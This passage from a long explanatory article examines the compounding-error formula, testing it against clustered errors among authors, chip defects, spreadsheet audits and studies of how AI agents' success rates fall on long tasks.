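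Counting each copied formula only once removes only some of the dependence between errors. Bradley and McDaid, who count spreadsheet errors that way, warn that formulas may still go wrong together if they use the same or related functions or lie close to one another. The results from one part of a spreadsheet may therefore not represent the rest. They suggest checking formulas chosen at random from the whole spreadsheet instead of working through it in order. In a specification, this would spread the sample across many blocks and make a single faulty definition less likely to dominate the estimate.

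## What happens when clauses, or authors, differ in how error-prone they are?

The compounding formula also uses the same error rate for every clause and author, although some clauses are harder to write and some authors make more mistakes. If the average error rate stays at 1%, differences between the clauses of one specification raise P slightly above the formula's result, while differences between authors can lower it far below.

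### Easy and hard clauses

Take a specification in which 290 clauses are simple and have an error rate of 0.2% each, while ten are full of nested "until" operators and have an error rate of 24.2%. The average is still 1% and the expected number of errors is still 3. If the errors are independent,

P = 1 - 0.998^290 × 0.758^10 = 96.5%

The uniform formula gives 95.1%. It can never give too high an answer in a case like this, because of the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For any n positive numbers, the nth root of their product is at most their ordinary average. Here the numbers are the probabilities that each clause is right, 1 - p₁, 1 - p₂ and so on, and their average is 1 - p̄, where p̄ is the average error rate. Raising both sides to the power n gives

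(1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…(1 - pₙ) ≤ (1 - p̄)^n

The left side is the true probability of a perfect specification, and the right side is the value the uniform formula gives. They are equal only if every clause has the same error rate.

The gap is negligible unless some clauses have very high rates. If half the clauses have a rate of 0.5% and half have 1.5%, P is still 95.1%. To get a single rate for the specification with ten hard clauses, an analyst can take the 300th root of the left side and subtract it from 1, which gives 1.11%. This figure is a safe substitute for the individual rates. For any number of errors, a specification with a uniform rate of 1.11% is at least as likely as the real one to contain that many or more, by a result reported in *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019).

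Unequal rates also make the number of errors more predictable. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, for a given average rate, the count is most spread out when all the rates are equal. *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality* (Nedelman and Wallenius, 1986) reports that many writers have called it surprising that unequal rates lower the variance. This happens because a clause with error rate p adds p(1 - p) to the variance, so a clause that is very likely to be wrong adds less variance per expected error. With the ten hard clauses, the variance falls from 3.0 to 2.4, and the chance of five or more errors falls from 18% to 16%.

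The location of the errors matters more to the author. The ten hard clauses account for 2.42 of the 3 expected errors. Making all 290 simple clauses perfect would lower P only to 93.7%, but reducing the error rate of the ten hard ones to 0.2% would lower it to 45.2%. Complexity measures like those Bregar proposed for spreadsheet formulas might help an author find the hard clauses.

### Careful and careless authors

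Now let all 300 clauses in a specification have the same error rate, but let that rate depend on who writes them. Nine authors in ten are careful and get 0.2% of clauses wrong. The tenth gets 8.2% wrong. The average across authors is again 1%, since 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%. A careful author's specification contains an error 45.2% of the time, and a careless author's practically always does. If each author writes one specification, the share with an error is

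P = 0.9 × 45.2% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 51%

The uniform formula's 95.1% is far too high. The general rule behind this is *Jensen's inequality*. If a function's graph curves upwards, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The chance of a perfect specification, (1 - p)^300, is such a function of the error rate p. It is 54.8% at an error rate of 0.2%, 4.9% at 1%, and less than one in a hundred billion at 8.2%. Raising an author's error rate from 1% to 8.2% can lower this chance by only 4.9 percentage points, because it can't fall below zero, while lowering the rate from 1% to 0.2% raises it by about 50.

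| How the 1% average arises | P | Chance of five or more errors | Variance of the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clause and author alike | 95.1% | 18% | 3.0 |
| 290 easy clauses and ten hard ones | 96.5% | 16% | 2.4 |
| Nine careful authors and one careless one | 51% | 10% | 54.6 |

The two kinds of variation have opposite effects because a hard clause can make a specification wrong even if all its other clauses are right, while a careless author's errors affect only the specifications that author writes. Variation between authors reduces P by less when they share the work. P rises from 51% to 60% if three authors chosen at random each write 100 of the 300 clauses, to 79% if ten authors write 30 each, and back to 95.1% if every clause has a different author.

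Variation between authors is also a kind of dependence. For any one author in the example, errors are independent. But a reviewer who doesn't know the author learns something from each clause. Before reading anything, the reviewer should give a 10% chance that the author is careless and a 1% chance that any given clause is wrong. If the first clause is wrong, the chance that the author is careless jumps to 82%, because careless authors write 82% of all wrong clauses. The chance that the next clause is wrong is then

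0.82 × 8.2% + 0.18 × 0.2% ≈ 6.8%

Correct clauses are weaker evidence of whether an author is careless. Twenty in a row lower the chance of carelessness only from 10% to 2%. Because carelessness can only raise a clause's chance of being wrong, the errors are associated in the sense that Esary and colleagues defined. The formula, evaluated at the average error rate, therefore gives an upper limit on P.

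Real organisations seem to differ this much. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited five spreadsheets from each of five organisations and confirmed every error with the spreadsheet's builder. They found no errors in the five from a small consulting company with "a culture that demands excellence". Another organisation had two spreadsheets with no errors and two with 22 and 44 errors, built in offices a few miles apart. Size explains some of the contrast, since two large companies in the sample had enormous spreadsheets. The builders were also volunteers. Still, a single error rate would describe these organisations badly.

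### The negative binomial formula

A more realistic model lets error rates vary continuously across authors instead of sorting authors into two types. Let m = np be the expected number of errors averaged over all authors, which is 3 in the running example. Let λ be the expected number for one author, such as 0.6 for a careful author and 24.6 for a careless one. That author writes a perfect specification with probability about e^(-λ), by the approximation in the first section. The probability that an unknown author writes a perfect specification is then the average of e^(-λ) over all authors.

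The usual choice for the spread of λ is the *gamma distribution*, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. With mean m and a shape parameter k, its density is

f(λ) = (k/m)^k × λ^(k-1) × e^(-kλ/m) / Γ(k)

Here Γ(k), the gamma function, is part of the constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying the density by e^(-λ) changes only the exponent, from -kλ/m to -(1 + k/m)λ. The integral of λ^(k-1) × e^(-cλ) over all positive λ is Γ(k)/c^k, so the average of e^(-λ) is

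(k/m)^k / (1 + k/m)^k = (1 + m/k)^(-k)

Subtracting this from 1 and writing np for m gives

P = 1 - (1 + np/k)^(-k)

Under this model, the number of errors follows the *negative binomial distribution*. The standard deviation of the authors' error rates is p/√k, so a small k means large differences between authors and strong clustering. As k grows, the differences vanish and (1 + np/k)^(-k) approaches e^(-np), so P approaches 1 - e^(-np), the approximate form of the compounding formula.

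The table gives the results for 300 clauses at an average rate of 1%.

| k | Standard deviation of authors' error rates | P | Average number of errors in a specification that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (all authors alike) | 0 | 95.0% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 92.7% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 90.5% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 84.0% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 62.2% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 |
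| 0.1 | 3.2% | 29.1% | 10.3 |

Clustering also slows the growth of P with size. When k is 1, P reaches 95% at about 1,900 clauses, instead of 300 if all authors are alike. But clustering makes almost no difference when errors are rare, because few specifications would contain two errors even without it. At an error rate of 0.017% per clause, P for 300 clauses is 5.0% if all authors are alike and 4.9% if k is 1. Differences between authors therefore can't make a low target such as 5% much easier to reach.

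The idea that people differ in their liability to mishaps goes back to Greenwood and Yule's study of accidents among munitions workers, *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (1920). Treibergs (2011), in *Munitions Example*, works through their figures for 647 women who made high-explosive shells during the First World War. Over five weeks, 447 had no accident and 26 had three or more. If all the women had been equally at risk, about 406 would have had none and about 8 three or more. The negative binomial distribution gives 443 and 21, which is much closer.

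To fit the distribution, Treibergs used only the mean and variance of the counts:

k = mean² / (variance - mean)

The women's accidents had a mean of 0.47 and a variance of 0.69, so k was about 0.95. If everyone had the same risk, the mean and variance would be about equal and k would be very large.

A good fit doesn't prove that people differ, however. Greenwood and Yule distinguished between people who differ in risk from the start and people whose risk changes after a first accident. Either can produce negative binomial counts, so counting errors per specification can't establish whether some authors are careless or one mistake leads to another. The estimate of k can also give the wrong P when the real spread of error rates is far from a gamma distribution. For the nine careful authors and one careless one, the mean of 3 and variance of 54.6 give a k of 0.17 and a P of 40%, but the correct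 P is 51%. Under the fitted gamma distribution, half the authors would have error rates below about 0.07%, but the careful authors in the example all have a rate of 0.2%.

### Clustered defects on silicon wafers

The best-tested use of this mathematics is in chip manufacturing. Manufacturers make many chips at once on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon, and the *yield* is the share of chips that work. A chip without spare parts works only if all its components do, so early models estimated the yield as e^(-np), the approximation to the compounding formula.

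Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev recount in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture* that by 1964 engineers had found this formula badly pessimistic for large chips. Defects cluster on the wafer, so some chips get many and others get none. In *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, Murphy (1964) let the density of defects vary from chip to chip, using a triangular distribution. R. B. Seeds later used an exponential distribution, which is equivalent to setting k to 1. For chips with three faults on average, the independent formula gives a yield of 5%, Murphy's 10% and Seeds's 25%.

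The gamma distribution had better evidence. Stapper (1973), in *Defect density distribution for LSI yield calculations*, described how to measure defect densities by experiment and found that they appeared to follow gamma distributions. Gamma-distributed densities lead to the negative binomial formula, which the American industry's 1997 technology roadmap adopted, according to Semiconductor Digest. Engineers still use it. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026), for example, prefers it to the independent model because it captures clustering.

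Bogdanov and colleagues calculate how much clustering of defects changes a chip's yield when each component has a one in ten million chance of being faulty. For a chip with 256,000 components, the yield is 97.4% if defects are independent and 97.6% if they cluster with a k of 0.2. For a chip with 64 million components, the yields are 0.12% and 49% respectively.

These are model calculations, but manufacturers have seen similar errors in practice. Tegethoff and Chen, who studied circuit board assembly, report that predictions that assume independent defects underestimate yield by up to a factor of ten. The uniform formula is off by the same factor in the example of careful and careless authors, where it gives 4.9% as the share of perfect specifications but the true share is 49%.

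Chip testing also has a parallel to the reviewer who learns about an author from one wrong clause. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used data from 77,000 IBM microprocessors to show that chips which passed their first test were more likely to fail early in use if many of their neighbours on the wafer had been faulty.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the model to several levels, because defect rates vary between regions of a wafer, between wafers and between batches. In their example of 64 million components, a second level of variation raises the yield from 49% to 74%. Error rates in specifications could also vary at several levels, such as between authors within an organisation and between organisations.

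Chip makers can estimate k well because they test large numbers of chips from the same production line. They typically find values between 0.3 and 7, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. Those values come from dust and chemistry, so there is no reason to expect the same range for authors. Even if that range did apply, P for the 300-clause specification could be anywhere from 51% to 92%.

### One specification by a known author

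An organisation can predict the total number of errors in a large collection of specifications from its authors' average error rate, however much the authors differ. To predict how many specifications contain an error, it also needs to know how the error rate varies between authors.

The average can be badly wrong for a single specification by a known author. In the example with two types of author, 51% is the right probability for someone who knows nothing about the author. Once the author's type is known, P is either 45%, with 0.6 expected errors, or practically 100%, with 24.6 expected errors. The average of 3 expected errors is far from the correct number for either type.

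In practice, an author's error rate has to be estimated from their earlier work, which may be a small sample. The gamma distribution gives a simple way to combine that record with the average for all authors:

estimated rate = (k + errors found) / (k/p + clauses checked)

If p is 1% and k is 1, the average for all authors counts as much as one error in 100 clauses of an author's own work. If a reviewer has checked 300 of the author's earlier clauses and found every error in them, the negative binomial formula gives the chance of at least one error in the author's next 300-clause specification, with p replaced by the estimated rate and k replaced by k plus the number of errors found.

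| Errors in 300 earlier clauses | Estimated rate | P for the next 300 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier work checked | 1% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 43% |
| 3 | 1% | 89% |
| 6 | 1.75% | 98% |

An author who has written 300 clauses without an error thus still has a 43% chance of making at least one in the next 300. An author with three earlier errors has the same estimated error rate as an author with no record, but a higher P, because the earlier errors make it much less likely that the author is very careful. The calculation assumes that the new specification is about as difficult as the old ones.

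Without a record, the importance of a piece of work may be a poor guide to how careful its author was. Powell and colleagues had the impression that the two were not linked, though they did not measure this. One of the best spreadsheets they audited scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm. A financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating tax liabilities in the billions were error-prone and hard to understand.

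## Does the formula match the errors found in spreadsheets?

Several researchers have published error counts for individual spreadsheets, which can be used to test the compounding formula. The formula works well for spreadsheets by students who all built the same small model, but badly for spreadsheets collected from different organisations. The researchers did not make most of these comparisons themselves. Unless credited to someone else, the predicted figures below come from applying the earlier sections' formulas to the published counts.

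### Seventy-two students and one wall

In Panko's 1996 experiment, 72 business students each built a spreadsheet to price a wall in brick or in lava rock. They had 45 minutes and worked at home. The problem gave the wall's size, the cost of the materials and a profit margin of 30%. Labor was a crew of two working three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for fringe benefits. Panko chose a task that needs almost no specialist knowledge so that nobody could blame the errors on a hard problem.

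The students made 30 errors. Measured against Panko's 25-cell model solution, or 1,800 cells in all, that is the cell error rate of 1.7% mentioned earlier. The formula then gives

P = 1 - (1 - 30/1,800)^25 = 34.3%

The formula predicts about 25 wrong models out of 72. Panko found 27, or 38%. The number would typically vary by about four by chance, so the agreement is good. The formula also predicts how many models should have one error, two errors and so on.

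| Errors in the model | Models predicted | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 45 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 25 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 29 errors, but Panko reports 30. He writes that only two models had two errors and none had more, yet his list of the different mistakes (one made eleven times, five made twice and nine made once) adds up to 30. One of the two statements must be slightly wrong, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

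Because the 1.7% error rate comes from the same 72 models, this comparison tests only how the errors were spread among them. The 30 errors could all have been in two models, making 3% of the models wrong, or in 30 different models, making 42% wrong. The real figure is near the top of that range. The number of errors per model has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.30, so the errors were spread a little more evenly than they would be by chance. If the students had differed enough in carelessness to give a clustering parameter k of 0.4, only about 18 models would have been wrong. Milder differences are harder to exclude, since a k of 1 would give 21.

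The students' answers to a questionnaire also suggest that they were much alike. Panko asked 36 questions that might have separated the students who made errors from those who did not. Only three did, with small differences, and neither confidence nor prior knowledge was among the three. He concluded that the students who made errors this time might well build correct spreadsheets the next time.

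The error rate was not the same for every cell, however. Seventeen of the 30 errors were omissions, and in 11 of those the student forgot that the crew had two people. A student who makes only this mistake bids $998 for the brick wall instead of $1,373. Panko suspected that the wording of the problem had overloaded the students' memory. If the crew size counts as one cell, its error rate was 15.3%, while the other 24 cells had an average rate of 1.1%. Using these two rates in the formula instead of a uniform rate raises P only from 34.3% to 35.0%.

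It could do more harm in a spreadsheet that relies on risky operations. *Kale* (2026) tests a spreadsheet system designed to make changes such as sorting safer, and it also measured how often people made errors in an ordinary spreadsheet program. The error rates were between 30% and 83% for four of the five risks it studied. The paper calls these rates "orders of magnitude" larger than the 3.9% average for spreadsheet cells, though they are about 8 to 21 times as large. One operation with a 50% error rate makes a spreadsheet wrong at least half the time, however well its author writes the other cells.

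The result for the wall problem also holds in other groups. Panko and Sprague gave the problem to undergraduates and to two groups of MBA students, and Teo and Tan gave it to another 168 undergraduates. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists the results. The predictions below assume 25 cells in every case.

| Group | Spreadsheets | Cell error rate | Predicted share with errors | Share found with errors |
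|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (Panko and Sprague) | 102 | 2.2% | 43% | 35% |
| MBA students with little experience | 26 | 2.1% | 41% | 35% |
| MBA students with more experience | 17 | 1.1% | 24% | 24% |
| Undergraduates (Teo and Tan) | 168 | 2.1% | 41% | 42% |

The formula predicts that 41% of all 313 spreadsheets have errors, and the researchers found errors in 38%. The table may not be entirely new evidence, since Panko and Sprague's paper has nearly the same title as the 1996 paper and might include some of the same students.

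The wall problem has since become a benchmark for research on spreadsheet errors, according to *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023). In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026), an AI tool produced the right numbers for the problem but no formulas, then built a perfect model after a second prompt. The students' error rates are therefore a poor guide to spreadsheets written by AI.

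### Twenty-five working spreadsheets

Powell and colleagues audited 25 workbooks (spreadsheet files, which can hold many sheets) from five organisations. These are a harder test because their authors, tasks and sizes varied. Two researchers audited each workbook independently and pooled their findings. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. The text of the paper also gives the total as 177, but the counts for the 25 workbooks add up to 117.

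The 25 workbooks averaged 4.68 errors each. If errors were independent and every workbook had the same expected number, the share without any would be e^(-4.68), or 0.9%, and the expected number of error-free workbooks would be 0.2. Powell and colleagues found nine, including the five from the small consulting company. Another workbook had 44 errors.

The variance of the counts is 90.5, which is 19 times the mean. If errors were independent and occurred at one rate, the variance and mean would be about equal. The negative binomial formula from the previous section, which allows for clustering, matches the observed share of clean workbooks if k is about 0.4. The next table compares both models with the audit.

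| Errors in the workbook | Predicted, independent errors | Predicted, k = 0.4 | Workbooks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9 |
| 1–2 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3–5 | 12.9 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 6–10 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 11 or more | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3 |

The match in the first row isn't evidence for the formula, because k was chosen to produce it. But the same k also comes close in the other four rows, where the independent model is badly wrong. The independent model predicts that about half the workbooks would have between three and five errors, but only three workbooks did.

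Estimating k from the mean and variance, as Treibergs did for the munitions workers, gives a lower value, 0.26, and predicts about 12 clean workbooks. Most of the difference comes from the workbook with 44 errors. Without it, the same method gives 0.43. With only 25 workbooks, k is uncertain, but any value in this range means strong clustering.

Some of this clustering comes from differences in file size, so a k of 0.4 overstates how much the spreadsheet authors' error rates differed. The files ranged from 45 to 7,450 kilobytes, with an average of 1,463. If errors were proportional to file size, the largest file would be expected to have about 24 errors and the smallest about 0.1. Powell and colleagues did not publish the size of each workbook, so nobody can separate the effect of size from that of carelessness.

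But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two large companies supplied some "astonishingly large and complex" workbooks, yet their ten workbooks had 40 errors in total, slightly fewer per workbook than average. The college's five workbooks had 70. The following table shows whether the formula matches the errors better when each organisation has its own average.

| Organisation | Errors in five workbooks | Clean workbooks predicted from its own average | Clean workbooks found |
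|---|---|---|---|
| Large company A | 17 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Large company B | 23 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Consulting company | 7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| College | 70 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Small consulting company | 0 | 5.0 | 5 |

The predicted number of clean workbooks rises from 0.2 to 6.5, but five of those belong to the small consulting company, where the average was zero errors and the formula was therefore bound to be right. The other consulting company's workbooks had 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 errors, which is as even as the students' results. In the college and the two large companies, good and bad workbooks came from the same organisation, so an organisation's own average was a poor guide to any one of its workbooks.

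Other audits show similar contrasts at a smaller scale. Clermont and colleagues audited three workbooks from one company and found errors in 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7% of the cells, according to a literature review by Powell and colleagues. The review also describes an inspection by Hicks of one large spreadsheet with 19 modules. The inspectors found 45 errors, all in five of the modules. If the modules were equally large and the errors independent, about 17 modules should have contained at least one error.

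### The 94% figure

Most writers on spreadsheets conclude more simply from field audits that nearly all large spreadsheets contain errors. Thorne and Collins (2026) still present this as established in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, along with a cell error rate of roughly 1% to 5%. In *How to review a spreadsheet*, the accountancy body ICAEW uses the compounding argument to explain why people say that as many as 90% of spreadsheets contain a mistake.

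The best-known figure for the share of spreadsheets with errors is 94%. In his 2016 paper, Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that inspectors had examined intensively, usually for several days each. About 80 had errors, which he considers consistent with the formula. Some inspectors ignored small mistakes. According to the notes in Panko's 2000 paper, Coopers and Lybrand counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and KPMG counted only "major errors". Each firm still found errors that serious in 91% of its spreadsheets. Counting every error could only have raised that share.

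Powell and colleagues examined an earlier version of the table, which had 88 spreadsheets and also averaged 94%. They object that three of the seven sources were unpublished and that most gave little or no information about what counted as an error or how the spreadsheets were checked. In the source with the most spreadsheets, all 30 had errors, but the errors counted were auditors' "issues" in first versions, as described earlier. There may also be a selection effect, since companies are more likely to pay for a long inspection when a spreadsheet is large, complicated or already under suspicion.

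Even if the 94% is right, it is weak support for the formula. If errors are independent and average 2.8 per spreadsheet, 6% of spreadsheets will be clean, but these spreadsheets probably had far more errors. The 30 in the largest source had an average of 2,182 unique formulas, so an error rate of 1% would mean about 22 errors in each. If the other 55 were of similar size, the formula predicts that practically none of the 85 would be clean, but about five were. With a k of 1, the negative binomial formula gives a P of 96% for a spreadsheet with 22 expected errors. Almost any statistical model predicts a high share of faulty spreadsheets once they are large, so a high share can't show that errors are independent.

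By coincidence, an earlier audit of 50 workbooks also found errors in 94% of them. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports 483 separate errors in 47 workbooks and none in the other three. The average over all 50 was 9.7, so the independent model predicts that none would be clean. A k of about 1.3 reproduces the three clean workbooks. It also predicts a median of 8 errors among the workbooks that had any, close to the observed median of 7.

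The same research team found errors in 94% of one sample and 64% of another, but the samples and the rules for counting errors both differed. In the audit of 50 workbooks, the team counted numbers typed into formulas as errors, which made up 182 of the 483 errors, and could not ask the developers what they had intended. In the audit of 25, the team mostly ignored typed-in numbers and, after talking to the developers, left out any issue that was poor practice or not an error. If every issue had counted as an error, 21 of those 25 workbooks (84%) would have been faulty.

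### Did the auditors miss errors?

Panko instead attributes the low error counts to auditors working too fast. The auditors of the 50 workbooks spent an average of 3.25 hours on each, while he puts the intensive inspections at about one person-week. An older study by Cragg and King offers some support for this. Its single auditor spent about two hours on each of 20 spreadsheets and found errors in only five.

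Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, give the fullest version of the criticism. They say that people who inspect program code miss many more errors when they cover more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. They also distrust the audit's heavy use of software, which located 82% of the errors the audit reported. In their own test, five people checked whether two software tools had usefully marked any of 97 errors that students had made naturally. They recorded only five useful marks out of 970 opportunities. Human inspectors found 56% of the same errors.

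The criticism is partly right. The median workbook in the audit had 193 unique formulas, so an auditor who spent the average time on it would have checked about 60 an hour, well within the limit. But the largest workbook had 4,081, so even if it received the longest audit, 15.3 hours, the auditor had to check more than 260 an hour. The software test is less damaging because Aurigemma and Panko did not try the tool's maps of each sheet's structure, which had located 44% of the errors in the audit.

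Their criticism is also aimed at the 50 workbooks, not the 25, where two people audited each workbook and could consult its developer. Those auditors will have missed errors too. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can't detect when the developer has formulated the problem wrongly. The students' most common mistake in the wall task was leaving out the second worker, and an auditor who had never seen the instructions would have had no reason to look for one.

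But missed errors can't explain why so many workbooks were clean. If errors are independent and auditors notice each one with the same probability, the errors they notice are also independent, only rarer. The prediction of 0.9% clean workbooks already uses the average for noticed errors, so it doesn't depend on how many errors the auditors missed. Nine apparently clean workbooks would be likely only if auditors had been much less observant with some workbooks than with others.

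Missed errors affect how many of the nine workbooks were really clean. If k is 0.4 and the auditors found half of all errors, the true average is 9.4 errors per workbook and the negative binomial formula gives 28% clean, or seven out of 25. That raises the share with errors from 64% to 72%. For the share to reach 94% at the same k, workbooks would have to average about 450 errors and the auditors would have to have missed 99% of them. Panko's criticism can therefore explain part of the gap between 64% and 94%, but not most of it.

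### Can a firm produce clean work?

The five error-free workbooks from the small consulting company suggest that an error rate of 1% or more is not inevitable. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) argues that they were not due to chance. If a quarter of all corporate spreadsheets are error-free, the chance that five chosen at random all are is 0.25^5, or about one in a thousand.

This calculation exaggerates the evidence, since Croll singled out the company after seeing its results. A fairer calculation gives a 1.2% chance that any of the five organisations would have five clean workbooks if the nine clean ones were distributed among them at random. That is still low enough to suggest a real difference between the organisations.

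The auditors themselves raised only five issues in the company's five workbooks, compared with 376 in the other 20, so the result does not depend on lenient developers. It is less clear how the company achieved this. Croll assumes it tested its spreadsheets thoroughly and repeatedly, because he knows of no other way to produce large spreadsheets without errors. Powell and colleagues describe good design and documentation but not repeated testing, and they say most of the developers in their study did no testing as such.

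### From spreadsheets to 300 clauses

The formula predicted the students' results well because people of similar ability did the same task, which had a fixed size. Those conditions also hold for a 300-clause specification if a group of similar authors write comparable specifications. With a 1% error rate per clause, P is then about 95%. But the wall experiment can't confirm that figure, because the students' models had only 0.4 expected errors each, while the specification has 3, and clustering matters more as the expected number of errors grows.

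The formula fails for a mixed population. P would be 79% if specifications varied as much as the 50 workbooks did (k = 1.3), and 58% if they varied as much as the 25 workbooks did (k = 0.4). The 58% is probably too low for specifications that all have 300 clauses, because part of the clustering among the workbooks came from differences in their size.

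## Does the formula describe AI systems that carry out long tasks?

The compounding formula has also been used to argue that AI language models must fail at anything long. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 - e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In his posts setting out the argument, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e, but not that it can remove the problem. With e at 1%, an answer of 300 tokens would be right 4.9% of the time, the same as for 300 clauses.

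The argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that an answer never recovers once it has gone wrong. LeCun's slides for a debate at New York University stated the independence assumption, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun later called it strong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says that the algebra is fine and that the open question is whether real systems meet the assumptions.

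### Does success fall at a constant rate?

The most widely used data come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compares how long people need for a task with how often AI agents complete it. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code, over many steps. A model's 50% *time horizon* is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

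Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted METR's 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its success rate has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the compounding formula with minutes as the elements.

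If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because three stretches of work with an 80% chance of success each have a combined chance of about 51%. In METR's data, the horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough. But METR found that 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as 80% horizons, compared with the 3.1 times that a constant rate predicts. Agents failed at short tasks more often than the formula suggests.

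Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after a reanalysis had fitted the *Weibull distribution* to the data. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

e^(-(t/s)^w)

where s sets the scale and w the shape. A w of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower w seems to mean that the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

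*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this reading of w doesn't follow. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than exponentially, for the same reason that a mixture of careful and careless authors produces perfect specifications more often than the uniform formula predicts. The negative binomial formula with k = 1 gives a success probability of 1/(1 + np), which is METR's curve at one particular slope. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that the same curves could even come from tasks in which the failure rate rises.

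Running each task more than once gives better evidence. If a task has a constant failure rate, two runs of it both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of tasks if the mixture is the same at every length and the runs are independent. If the failure rate falls during a task, the matching length is more than double, and if it rises, less than double. For the median leading model in METR's data, Zhao's estimates put the matching length at only 1.3 or 1.4 times the original, depending on the data release.

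No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate, and the five leading models in the older release showed evidence against one. The newer release is less clear, because the result disappeared for tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from estimates. A low matching length also doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI system.

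The repeated runs are strong evidence against a uniform error rate. According to figures Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Agents can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so an average error rate describes few tasks well.

Even on tasks made of nearly identical steps, the formula can have the wrong shape. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, sent 200,000 prompts to three models, covering eight repetitive tasks such as addition and reversing a list. They report that (1 - r)^n, with r as the error rate per token, "does not fit the empirical data well". In their model, small inaccuracies build up over the whole input, and an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on a noise rate r, the length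 c and the number q of directions in which an error can push the answer. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 - e^(-1/(rc²))

It fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. The table compares four of these models, all set to 50% success at the same length.

| Length of task | Constant rate | Constant within tasks, differing between them (k = 1) | Weibull, w = 0.6 | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
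|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 70.7% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 93.8% |
| Same | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25.0% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 15.9% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 0.7% |

A prediction from the compounding formula could therefore be wrong by a factor of 90 for tasks ten times as long as those on which success was measured.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant within a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its trials. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, reaching that point would take 69 turns.

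To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. After a history without errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse the more errors the history contained, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one.

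A mistake can also do damage outside the conversation, for example by leaving a wrong value in a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates this damage from the effect of the record left in the conversation, and reports that removing the record makes things worse if the mistake itself remains.

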